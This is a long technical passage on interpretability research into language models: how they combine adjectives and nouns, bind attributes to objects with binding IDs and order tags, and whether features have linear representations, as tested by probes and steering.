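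The hidden states gave more consistent results. For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, at every fifth layer to predict the correct answer from the hidden state. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". The results were consistently above chance across models and layers, and for the first two tasks they were usually best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this information in their answers.

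The probes outperform the prompted model, but they have the advantage of training on labelled examples (4,481 from AddOne and about 60,000 from PLANE), whereas the model has to answer from a prompt. A probe might also do well by learning that the answer for "alleged" is usually "no", which requires information about the adjective but not about how it combines with the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the models use the information the probes find.

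A stricter probe could test the fixed-vector idea. If the hidden state is exactly u + v, a linear probe w gives the score w · u + w · v, one number for the adjective plus one for the noun. Suppose the answer is "yes" for adjective 1 with noun 1 and adjective 2 with noun 2, and "no" for the other two pairings. The two "yes" scores then have the same total as the two "no" scores, so no linear probe can score both "yes" pairs above both "no" pairs. A probe that succeeded on such items would be evidence that the hidden state encodes the combination of adjective and noun.

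### How a transformer can go beyond a fixed vector

A transformer can encode combinations of adjectives and nouns even though every layer only adds vectors to the residual stream. One way is to change the hidden state at the adjective before an attention head copies information from it to the noun. In "she poured a glass of red wine", "red" can attend to "glass", so its hidden state may already represent the colour of wine. The same head would then add a different vector to "wine" than it adds to "hair" in "she brushed her long red hair". In a model with a causal mask, this works only if a clue comes before the adjective, because "red" cannot attend to the noun after it. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, don't have this limit.

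Feed-forward layers can use the noun itself. Suppose that a head has added 1 unit of a general redness direction to both "wine" and "hair", and that each noun also has a coordinate of 1 for being wine or being hair. A feed-forward layer could then compute

max(0, redness + wine − 1)  and  max(0, redness + hair − 1)

The first number is 1 for red wine and 0 for white wine, red hair and red cars. The second is 1 only for red hair. If the layer adds a purple direction in proportion to the first number and an orange direction in proportion to the second, wine and hair end up with different colours.

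The same method can delete information. The number max(0, fakeness + firing − 1) is 1 for a fake gun and 0 for a real gun or a fake flower. If the layer subtracts this number along the firing direction, the fake gun loses its ability to fire and nothing else changes. A feed-forward layer can therefore produce the effect that Baroni and Zamparelli needed a separate matrix for. It can also respond to context, for example by adding a term for whether a crowd consists of paid actors.

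These calculations show what a transformer could do, and evidence that trained models encode combinations in this way comes from grammar. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits hidden states into an effect of the word, an effect of its grammatical class and an interaction between them. If being a noun added the same vector to every word, there would be no interaction. In the language models studied, the interaction grew with depth, and it was larger than the effect of the class itself for part of speech but not for grammatical role. If adjectives behave similarly, "blue" may add nearly the same vector to every noun in the early layers, while its effect in later layers depends more on the noun.

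## How a model keeps each colour with its own object

Even if "blue" adds nearly the same vector to every noun, a sum of word vectors doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. Suppose a single vector represents "a green square and a blue circle" as green + square + blue + circle. "A blue square and a green circle" has the same sum, so no later layer could recover from it which shape was blue. Researchers call this the binding problem, after a similar question in psychology about how people perceive a colour and a shape as belonging to one object.

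### One vector for each token

A transformer has a separate hidden state at every token, which makes it easier to keep each colour with its own object. The same attention head can attend to "green" at "square" and to "blue" at "circle", so the two nouns' vectors become square + green and circle + blue. To do this, the head only has to attend most to the nearest adjective.

The same problem arises when the text continues with "What colour is the circle? It is". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so a head there has to copy information from "blue", not "green". A head whose query matches any colour gives both words the same score, and the last token receives (green + blue)/2, whichever shape is blue. The query therefore has to match something that only the right colour has.

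A model could use an object's name to find its colour, but the first experiments on binding found that models often use a less obvious method. To use the name in "a blue circle", an attention head could attend to "circle" and read the colour from that noun's vector. In "the circle is blue", an earlier head could copy "circle" to the position of "blue", and the last token could then attend to the colour whose vector contains "circle".

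### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching tags to an object and its attribute. They call these tags binding IDs. If f stands for a word's content and b for a tag, the hidden states for pair number k are

object: f(object) + b_O(k)

attribute: f(attribute) + b_A(k)

Each tag is a pair of vectors, one for the object and one for the attribute, and neither vector depends on the word it marks. To answer a question about the circle, the model finds the circle's tag and then the attribute with the matching tag. If a match adds 4 to a head's score and nothing else differs, "blue" gets a weight of exp(4) / (exp(4) + 1), or about 0.98, and "green" gets about 0.02.

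In their main test, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30b short texts about two people, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked it to name the city where one of them lives. They couldn't observe a tag by itself, so they estimated the difference between two tags by averaging the second country's hidden states over many texts and subtracting the average for the first country. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves b_A(2) − b_A(1). Adding this difference to the first country's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags and leaves the countries in place.

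The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the original text.

| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | Names' tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Scores near 0 mean that the model almost always picked the other person's city. An edit that only disrupted the model would have left it right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original matches, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

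Feng and Steinhardt also shifted the positions that the model assigned to the two names until they were swapped. The answers hardly changed, so the tag is not just the token's place in the text. It is also not specific to people and countries. In texts with three pairs, they replaced the tags with ones estimated from sentences about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task and 0.31 for random vectors, which is about chance.

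Models do not always use this method. When a multiple-choice question listed its options first, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", the model Tulu-13B seemed to store each option's letter directly in the vectors at that option's text.

These tags also depend on each token having its own vector. If a model added the tagged colours together in a single vector, (green + tag 1) + (blue + tag 2) would equal (blue + tag 1) + (green + tag 2), and the model would again be unable to tell which colour belongs to which object.

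### Tags for order of mention

A year later, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tag mainly encodes order of mention. Each prompt listed seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with a phrase like "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the hidden states at the box's letter in the final phrase lay along a line, ordered from the first box mentioned to the last.

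Moving Box Z's hidden state along this line in steps of a fixed size changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone" and then to "map". A third step gave "map" again, and a fourth gave "string", skipping the coat, which was between the map and the string in the list. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of the line, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

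An item's order in the list and its token position usually rise together, so the researchers separated them by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list. This moves every token but leaves the order unchanged. The hidden states' positions on the line closely followed the order and were almost unrelated to the length of the filler. The line also appeared in texts that mentioned boxes and objects without putting the objects in the boxes. It therefore encodes where an item comes in the sequence and hardly encodes whether the items are related.

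A model needs more than one number to keep track of an object with several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that gave facts such as each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the hidden states at the place names formed a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along another. Moving a place name's hidden state across the grid changed which question the model answered with that place. In the same way, "blue" and "small" could share a first coordinate, for the circle's position in the order of objects, but differ in their second.

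Order alone works poorly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". When the question was what Tim loves, they replaced the last token's hidden state with one from another text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The answer then depends on what that hidden state contains:

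- **Order:** the second person in the original list loves jam.
- **Name:** Ann loves ale in the original list.
- **A pointer to the answer:** the model looks for "pie" and finds it.

With 20 people in the list, order determined the answers at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of those in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring places in the list, as if the model tracked position only roughly. The model made up for this by also using names and pointers. A formula combining all three methods predicted probabilities that had a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 to the model's. A formula using order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

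The pointer is useful because of the causal mask. In "a blue circle", the vector at "blue" can't contain information about "circle", which comes later, so the last token can't find the colour by matching on "circle" at that position. It can instead get a pointer to "blue" from the vector at "circle", then use the pointer to fetch that word.

Models vary widely in how many pairs they can keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 29 open models lists of people and tasks and estimated the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. The estimates ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, and 24 was the most they could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. Size alone did not explain the difference, since the Pythia models stayed between 3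 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

### How tags emerge in training

A transformer has no built-in tag for "the second pair". Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see what leads them to develop one. Each input had two pairs and a question. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the final "Bob" is the question and the answer is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising the pairs.

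Li and Webb averaged the hidden states at the last token over many inputs that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. They then subtracted one average and added the other, an edit that should make the network answer about the wrong pair. They computed the averages from half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half, so a vector that only meant "Bob" would have failed.

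With varied training data, the answer flipped to the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the whole vocabulary had five tokens. A network without attention also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the architecture. In their main task, completing patterns such as ABA, networks with small vocabularies first solved it using statistics about individual tokens and developed general role vectors only much later in training.

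The flip rates are strong evidence for a vector that means "first pair" or "second pair" whatever the entity. They are weaker evidence for binding IDs in the original sense, because the edit changes only the question and doesn't test for a matching tag on the attribute. The two pairs also always occupied the same four positions, so order of mention always matched token position. It is hard to say how the 44% carries over to English. "Blue" is usually an attribute and "circle" usually an object, but English has a far larger vocabulary, and many of its words can be either.

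### Two objects at one token

Sometimes a single token has to carry information about two objects. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-32B's hidden states for texts that describe eight characters one after another. At the tokens about one character, the probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. It used nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the probe's weights for the two traits. The model therefore has one direction for "this character is brave" and another for "the previous character was brave".

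The model uses the second kind of direction only for some purposes. In texts such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", replacing the hidden states at the sentence after Alice's changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" The same kind of replacement did not change which character the model named as tall, although the probe could find Alice's trait in those hidden states.

This limit matters in sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Neither fact about food is complete until the word "food", so that token, or the full stop after it, has to hold two bindings. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance when asked who does what, and much larger models often made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly got the combined sentences right too, but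 Bogdan and Lindsey do not know how.

### Fillers and roles

Separate directions for the current and the previous character suggest a general way to store several bindings in one vector. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that hidden states combine contents, or fillers, with the roles they play. In "a green square and a blue circle", "green" would be a filler and "colour of the square" its role. Paul Smolensky developed the mathematics behind this idea in the late 1980s.

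The formula is

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c

where each f is a filler's vector, each r is a role's vector, and W and c are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector that turn the result into a hidden state. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose that green is (2, 1), blue is (1, 3), the role "colour of the square" is (1, 0) and the role "colour of the circle" is (0, 1). Then green in the square's role is (2, 1, 0, 0), and blue in the circle's role is (0, 0, 1, 3).

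| Text | Plain sum of the colours | Sum of filler-role products |
|---|---|---|
| green square, blue circle | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| blue square, green circle | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

The second kind of sum differs between the two texts, and the last two numbers give the circle's colour. A linear step can recover each filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the role vectors don't have to be perpendicular.

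The representation is still a sum, but each term now depends on its role. For any one role, multiplying by r and then by W has the same effect as applying a single matrix to the filler, so the formula can also be written as

h = M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + c

Mitchell and Lapata's rule for phrases, Au + Bv, has this form, with one matrix for adjectives and one for nouns. There is then one direction in h for the square being blue and another for the circle being blue, rather than a single direction for blueness. Both come from the same vector for "blue".

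Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". Subjects and objects came from the same list of 77 occupations, so a plain sum of word vectors couldn't distinguish this sentence from "the chef will see the actor". They fitted the formula to one vector per sentence, which for language models was the hidden state at the full stop. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models.

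Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to change the model's answers. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the next word should be "actor". Researchers can change it to "linguist" by copying in hidden states from a sentence about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead changed it using the difference between linguist-as-subject and actor-as-subject, which they computed from their formula. The effects of the two methods across layers and token positions had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

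A simpler account could explain much of this evidence. It treats "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two unrelated concepts, each with its own direction, and goes back to a plain sum of directions. Zhang and McCoy object that this requires a huge number of concepts and ignores what the two concepts have in common. But the editing experiment doesn't show which account is right. Its filler vectors had 128 numbers, while the sentences used only 82 occupations and verbs, so the formula could give every pair of word and role its own unrelated vector.

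An exploratory test gave better evidence. The researchers left some filler-role pairs out of the fitting, and the formula still approximated the representations of inputs that contained those pairs. It could do this only by reusing what it had learned about the same filler and the same role in other pairs. All these tests used fixed patterns, with roles the researchers chose in advance. In ordinary text, it is less clear what the roles would be or how a model would assign one to each word.

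## The linear representation hypothesis and how it is tested

Word analogies, colour heads and binding tags all involve directions, but the experiments on them test different things. Showing that "queen" minus "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man" is different from showing that adding a vector changes a model's answer. Researchers have therefore proposed several versions of the linear representation hypothesis, which need different tests.

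### Versions of the hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the name in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their definition, each feature has a direction W, and a model represents several features at once as the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each x measures how strongly that feature is present. The hidden state at "creature" in "a fluffy blue creature" would then contain some amount of a blueness direction plus some amount of a fluffiness direction.

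Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition mixes up two claims: that every feature has a single direction, and that features combine by addition and get stronger by scaling. Olah considers addition and scaling much more important. If some features needed several dimensions, most methods for studying models would still work with small changes, but if features did not add, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a model's weights.

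The definition also leaves open how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from the weak version, which covers only some. Smith considers the weak version well supported but warns that finding many linear features is not strong evidence that all features are linear. A method that searches for directions will miss any features that are not represented as directions.

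Smith also doubts that a model must have an explicit representation of everything it can do. A chess program could use many small heuristics to move its knights correctly every time, without any vector that represents the rule about knights. In a later comment, Smith wrote that the post should have been more confident that the strong version is wrong.

Lee and colleagues point out that the strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some features have directions, so finding a feature without one doesn't contradict it.

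Park and colleagues ask instead what it means for one concept to have a linear representation, and find three answers in earlier research.

| Sense | What it means for gender |
|---|---|
| Subspace | "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" |
| Measurement | A linear probe can read from the hidden state whether the next word will be male or female |
| Intervention | Adding a vector to the hidden state makes "queen" more likely than "king" and changes nothing else, such as the language |

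Veitch (2023) explains in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the same work, that it isn't obvious that these go together. A model could have parallel word differences even if nobody could change its answers by adding a vector.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues show that all three senses can be connected at the end of a model, where it multiplies the final hidden state by the output vectors. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, since one word can't undergo both changes.

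Let h be the final hidden state and u(y) the output vector for token y. The softmax function divides every token's exponential by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is therefore a linear probe for whether the model gives "queen" a higher probability than "king". If the differences for all male-female word pairs are parallel, one direction works as a probe for all of them. This connects the subspace sense of linear representation with the measurement sense.

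Intervention generally needs another vector. Adding s to h changes the log ratio by s · (u(queen) − u(king)). To change gender without changing the language, s must have a positive dot product with the gender difference and a dot product of zero with the language difference. Suppose each output vector has two numbers, the gender difference is (1, 0), and the difference between English and French is (1, 1). The table shows how much each word's score rises when s is the gender difference itself and when s is (1, −1).

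| Word | Output vector | Adding (1, 0) | Adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

Adding (1, 0) makes the model favour female words but also French ones. Adding (1, −1) raises the scores of both female words by the same amount and doesn't change the scores of the two male words, so it changes only gender.

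An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and the dot product is the most familiar one. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, with ⟨a, b⟩ = 0 for separable concepts a and b

They estimate the matrix M from the model's vocabulary:

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

Here Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each component varies across tokens and how the components vary together. The estimate assumes that knowing a randomly chosen word is French gives little information about whether it is male or female.

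For the four words in the table, M has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The ordinary cosine between the gender and language differences is 0.71, but their causal inner product is 0. Multiplying M by the gender difference (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1), so M turns the probe for gender into the vector that changes only gender. Many matrices would meet the conditions, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they used the simplest.

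"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether 27 concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, it averaged the differences between the vectors of paired words, leaving out one pair, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along that average. For 26 concepts, the word pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

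They also steered the model after "Long live the". Originally, the two most likely next tokens were "king" and "King". After a small step along the vector for gender, "Queen" and "queen" came first, and after a step three times as long, "king" was no longer in the top five. They added the vector to the final hidden state, which no later layer processes, so this result follows almost directly from the formula for the log ratio. We can infer little from it about adding vectors earlier in a model, where many layers still process the sum.

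Most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and others raised this objection in 2024. These critics also showed that whitening, the change of coordinates behind the causal inner product, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts aren't separable.

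The objection doesn't explain the results for word pairs, because a random pair's difference would also be nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction. It also doesn't explain why related concepts, such as different verb forms, had inner products clearly above zero.

Relying on pairs of single tokens limits the concepts this method can cover. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender. Truthfulness has no suitable pair, since the falsehood of "The earth is flat" doesn't come from any single token. The Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's models, has no opposite to pair it with. Nguyen and Leng instead run the model on contrasting prompts, subtract the hidden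 states, scale each difference to the same length and add them up. Scaling prevents a few unusually long differences from determining the direction.

### Linear probes

Probes can test the measurement sense at any layer. A researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for example by whether its last noun refers to something blue.
2. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
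3. Find the vector w and the number b for which w · h + b best predicts the labels, usually with logistic regression, which turns this score into a probability.
4. Test the result on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on the new texts, one can read blueness along the direction w.

The result can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small GPT model trained on records of Othello, a two-player board game with black and white discs. In 2023, Nanda and others trained linear probes to read the board from the model's hidden states. Probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which might have suggested that the model didn't represent the board linearly. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or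 "yours") reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, once one knows whose turn it is. If the model stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. As with answers that depend on how an adjective and a noun are paired, no linear probe can then separate the two colours. A linear probe for "black" would therefore fail even on a network with a very clear direction for "mine".

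Other features have passed the test in several models. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and Pythia, of truthfulness in Llama 2, and of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in both Llama 2 and Pythia.

A high score can come from the probe or the data instead of the feature. With 4,096 numbers per text, logistic regression has enough freedom to perfectly separate 1,000 texts with random labels. Testing the probe on new texts exposes this overfitting. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control, which trains the same kind of probe on an arbitrary task and compares the two scores.

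Neither control detects a feature that happens to accompany the intended one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, that separates prompts requiring reasoning from prompts requiring factual recall. It measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

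In Nabi's first dataset, the reasoning prompts were usually longer than the others, and a classifier using only prompt length scored 0.994. Nabi then built a set of 400 prompts with similar lengths in both groups, which reduced the length classifier's score to 0.66. On this set, a single direction in the hidden states scored 1.00, and a probe with random labels scored 0.48. But a classifier using only which words each prompt contained still scored 0.991, so the direction may encode little more than the vocabulary of maths problems.

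A failed linear probe also doesn't show that the information is missing. In 2021, White and others recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones. Anyone who tested the Othello model only for black and white would have seen a similar gap, even though linear probes can recover the board when the pieces are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's.

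### Steering

Steering tests the intervention sense. The researcher computes a direction, often the average hidden state for texts with the feature minus the average for texts without it. While the model processes a new text, the researcher adds this vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and lets the later layers run as usual. In Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the new hidden state is

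h + a‖h‖w

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength. With a = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the hidden state.

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will change what it writes. A steering experiment therefore needs to compare the chosen direction with random ones and measure how much the steering affects unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker did both in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured side effects as the change in the models' next-token probabilities after neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects.

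One of their tests used 4,000 trivia questions that the models could answer with "I don't know". They steered towards "unknown", using the average for questions the models couldn't answer correctly minus the average for questions they could. They counted a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and as confident if in at least four. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more of these answers became "I don't know".

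| Model | Uncertain, steered | Uncertain, random direction | Confident, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The random direction shows that uncertain answers change somewhat under any push, but the chosen direction had a much larger effect. Steering also turned 3% to 11% of one group of wrong answers into correct ones, but random directions did this for 6% to 9%, so these corrections are weak evidence that the model had recovered a fact.

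Comparing two directions at strengths that cause equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences is fairer than using the same strength for both, because equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. The two directions may still disturb trivia answers unequally.

### Why readable does not mean used

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but later layers may not use it. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for blue things and 0 for others, and every later weight that multiplies this number is zero. A probe would identify blue things perfectly, but changing the number would not affect the output.

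A probe can also rely on a spurious correlation. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which the French texts are mostly about men. A probe for French trained on these texts could partly rely on the direction for male, and adding the probe's direction to a hidden state would change gender as well as language.

Even when the model does use a feature, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose that the vectors for blue things differ from those for other things by (1, 1) on average, and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear probe relies mostly on the second coordinate and has the direction (0.11, 1). If the values follow a bell curve, this probe ranks a random blue thing above a random other thing 77% of the time, compared with 67% for (1, 1). But adding (0.11, 1) to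 a vector hardly changes the first coordinate, which later layers may depend on.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions between the two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means that only the direction matters. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for variation within the groups, as the best probe in the example does. When λ is very large, the correction disappears and w points along Δμ.

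They tested 14 directions from this family on truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and on sentiment, using Yelp reviews. The table compares the best probe with Δμ. The ranges cover the three models and, for probing, both features. Steering effects are given as multiples of Δμ's effect when the side effects are equal.

| Test | Best probe | Δμ |
|---|---|---|
| Probing (AUROC) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
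| Steering truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
| Steering sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering vector, and no other direction in the family did clearly better than Δμ. For sentiment, a direction between the extremes steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so it may have come from differences between the texts. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and in 59 of 60 cases the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ as the best probe was.

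Readability is still relevant to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept's direction lines up with a model's own output and compared this with the largest effect of steering. Across 24 groups of concepts, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Readability through the model's own unembedding therefore seems to be a better guide to steering than readability through a separately trained probe.

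### Which representations count as the same

Software stores both probes and steering vectors as lists of numbers, but the two behave differently when the coordinates change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* uses this difference to argue that researchers should specify which coordinate changes they treat as leaving a representation the same. Mathematicians call such a collection of changes a group, and the group's action is how those changes affect each vector.

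Suppose a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1), and we double the first coordinate of every hidden state. The steering vector must become (2, 1) to cause the same change as before, and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Their dot product is still 2, so the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount. But their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, although the feature has not changed.

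The paper sorts common measurements by the changes they survive:

- **Any invertible linear map plus a shift** preserves the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans, and whether two differences are parallel.
- **Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling** also preserve angles between directions, and therefore their cosines.
- **Rotations, reflections and shifts without scaling** also preserve distances, so a claim about how long a steering vector should be belongs here.

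Researchers often support the hypothesis with cosines, although its usual versions don't involve angles or lengths. A cosine of 0.9 between a probe and a steering vector is evidence only if the coordinates that training happened to produce are meaningful.

At some points in a transformer, the cosines between vectors depend on how the model is written down rather than on what it computes. Doubling all of a head's queries and halving all its keys leaves every attention score unchanged. In standard attention, so does stretching one dimension of the queries and shrinking the same dimension of the keys by the same factor. This second change alters the cosines between keys, even though the model does exactly what it did before.

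The paper accepts the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles are facts about that model, but argues that a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are similar across training runs. It also concludes that the causal inner product at least makes the dispute over random vectors precise, because both sides can ask whether it is the right way to measure angles.

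Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on transferring directions between models show that this distinction matters in practice. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. They transferred steering vectors using the map from the first model to the second, and probes using the transpose of the map from the second to the first. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing, while the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of the loss in steering may come from errors in the maps.

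### A version that a test can refute

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose that every claim should fix four things:

- the model M
- the location l, such as the hidden state at the last token after layer 15
- the feature f, together with a measure of error and the largest error that still counts as success
- the data D, the texts on which the claim should hold

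They then separate two claims about this setting. The first concerns formation, and holds if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

average error of (W h + b) as a prediction of f ≤ ε

where the average is over the texts in D and ε is the largest acceptable error. A good linear probe is direct evidence for formation. The claim about use holds if changing the representation at l in a specified way causes the matching change in the model's output, which researchers can test by steering.

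Someone could claim, for example, that a linear probe on layer 15 of a certain model can detect whether a noun refers to something blue, with at most 5% error, when the adjective comes directly before the noun. A single experiment could refute this. It would be a separate claim that the model uses this information, which could be tested by adding the blueness vector at the word "creature" and checking whether the model answers "blue" when asked about the creature's colour.

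So the Othello results do not conflict, because they are about different features. The same model can represent "mine" linearly and "black" non-linearly at the same layer. Similarly, an experiment on Llama 2 can't refute a claim about Gemma, and a direction found in film reviews may not exist in legal contracts.

Each result, however, covers very little. Lee and colleagues point out that new models keep replacing old ones, so researchers would have to retest the same feature each time. The definition also depends on ε, since a feature that fails at 5% error may pass at 20%. Because W can have several rows, the formation test allows features with more than one dimension, such as latitude and longitude together. Passing it shows only that a linear map can read the feature, which is weaker than Elhage, Hume and colleagues' claim that each feature has one direction.

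Lee and colleagues also find that many papers cite the hypothesis only to justify using linear probes, steering or similar tools. These papers' findings can still be valid if the feature they study is not linear, but a non-linear method might have found more.

### The gap between theory and experiment

If the location is fixed, the theory again fails to match the experiments, because it covers only the last layer, while the clearest directions in experiments appear around the middle layers. The log ratio formula can't explain the directions in the middle layers, because it works only where the model multiplies a hidden state directly by the output vectors.

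Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment both work best in the middle layers and get worse in later ones. Probes for place and time stop improving about halfway through the model. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer 44% of the way through each model. Its probing score, averaged over the features they studied, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. But several known examples of non-linear representations come from last layers.

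One possible explanation is that the highest layers mostly encode the next token. A feature of the text so far, such as whether a review is positive, may matter less there once the model has used it to predict that token. This wouldn't explain why the middle layers represent such features linearly.

### Whether a direction holds across contexts

A direction found in one set of texts may work on another even when a direction computed from the new texts looks different. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. Their effect depended mainly on which questions the researchers applied them to, and much less on which questions they were computed from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, for instance, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, but vectors computed from any of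 the datasets worked on that one.

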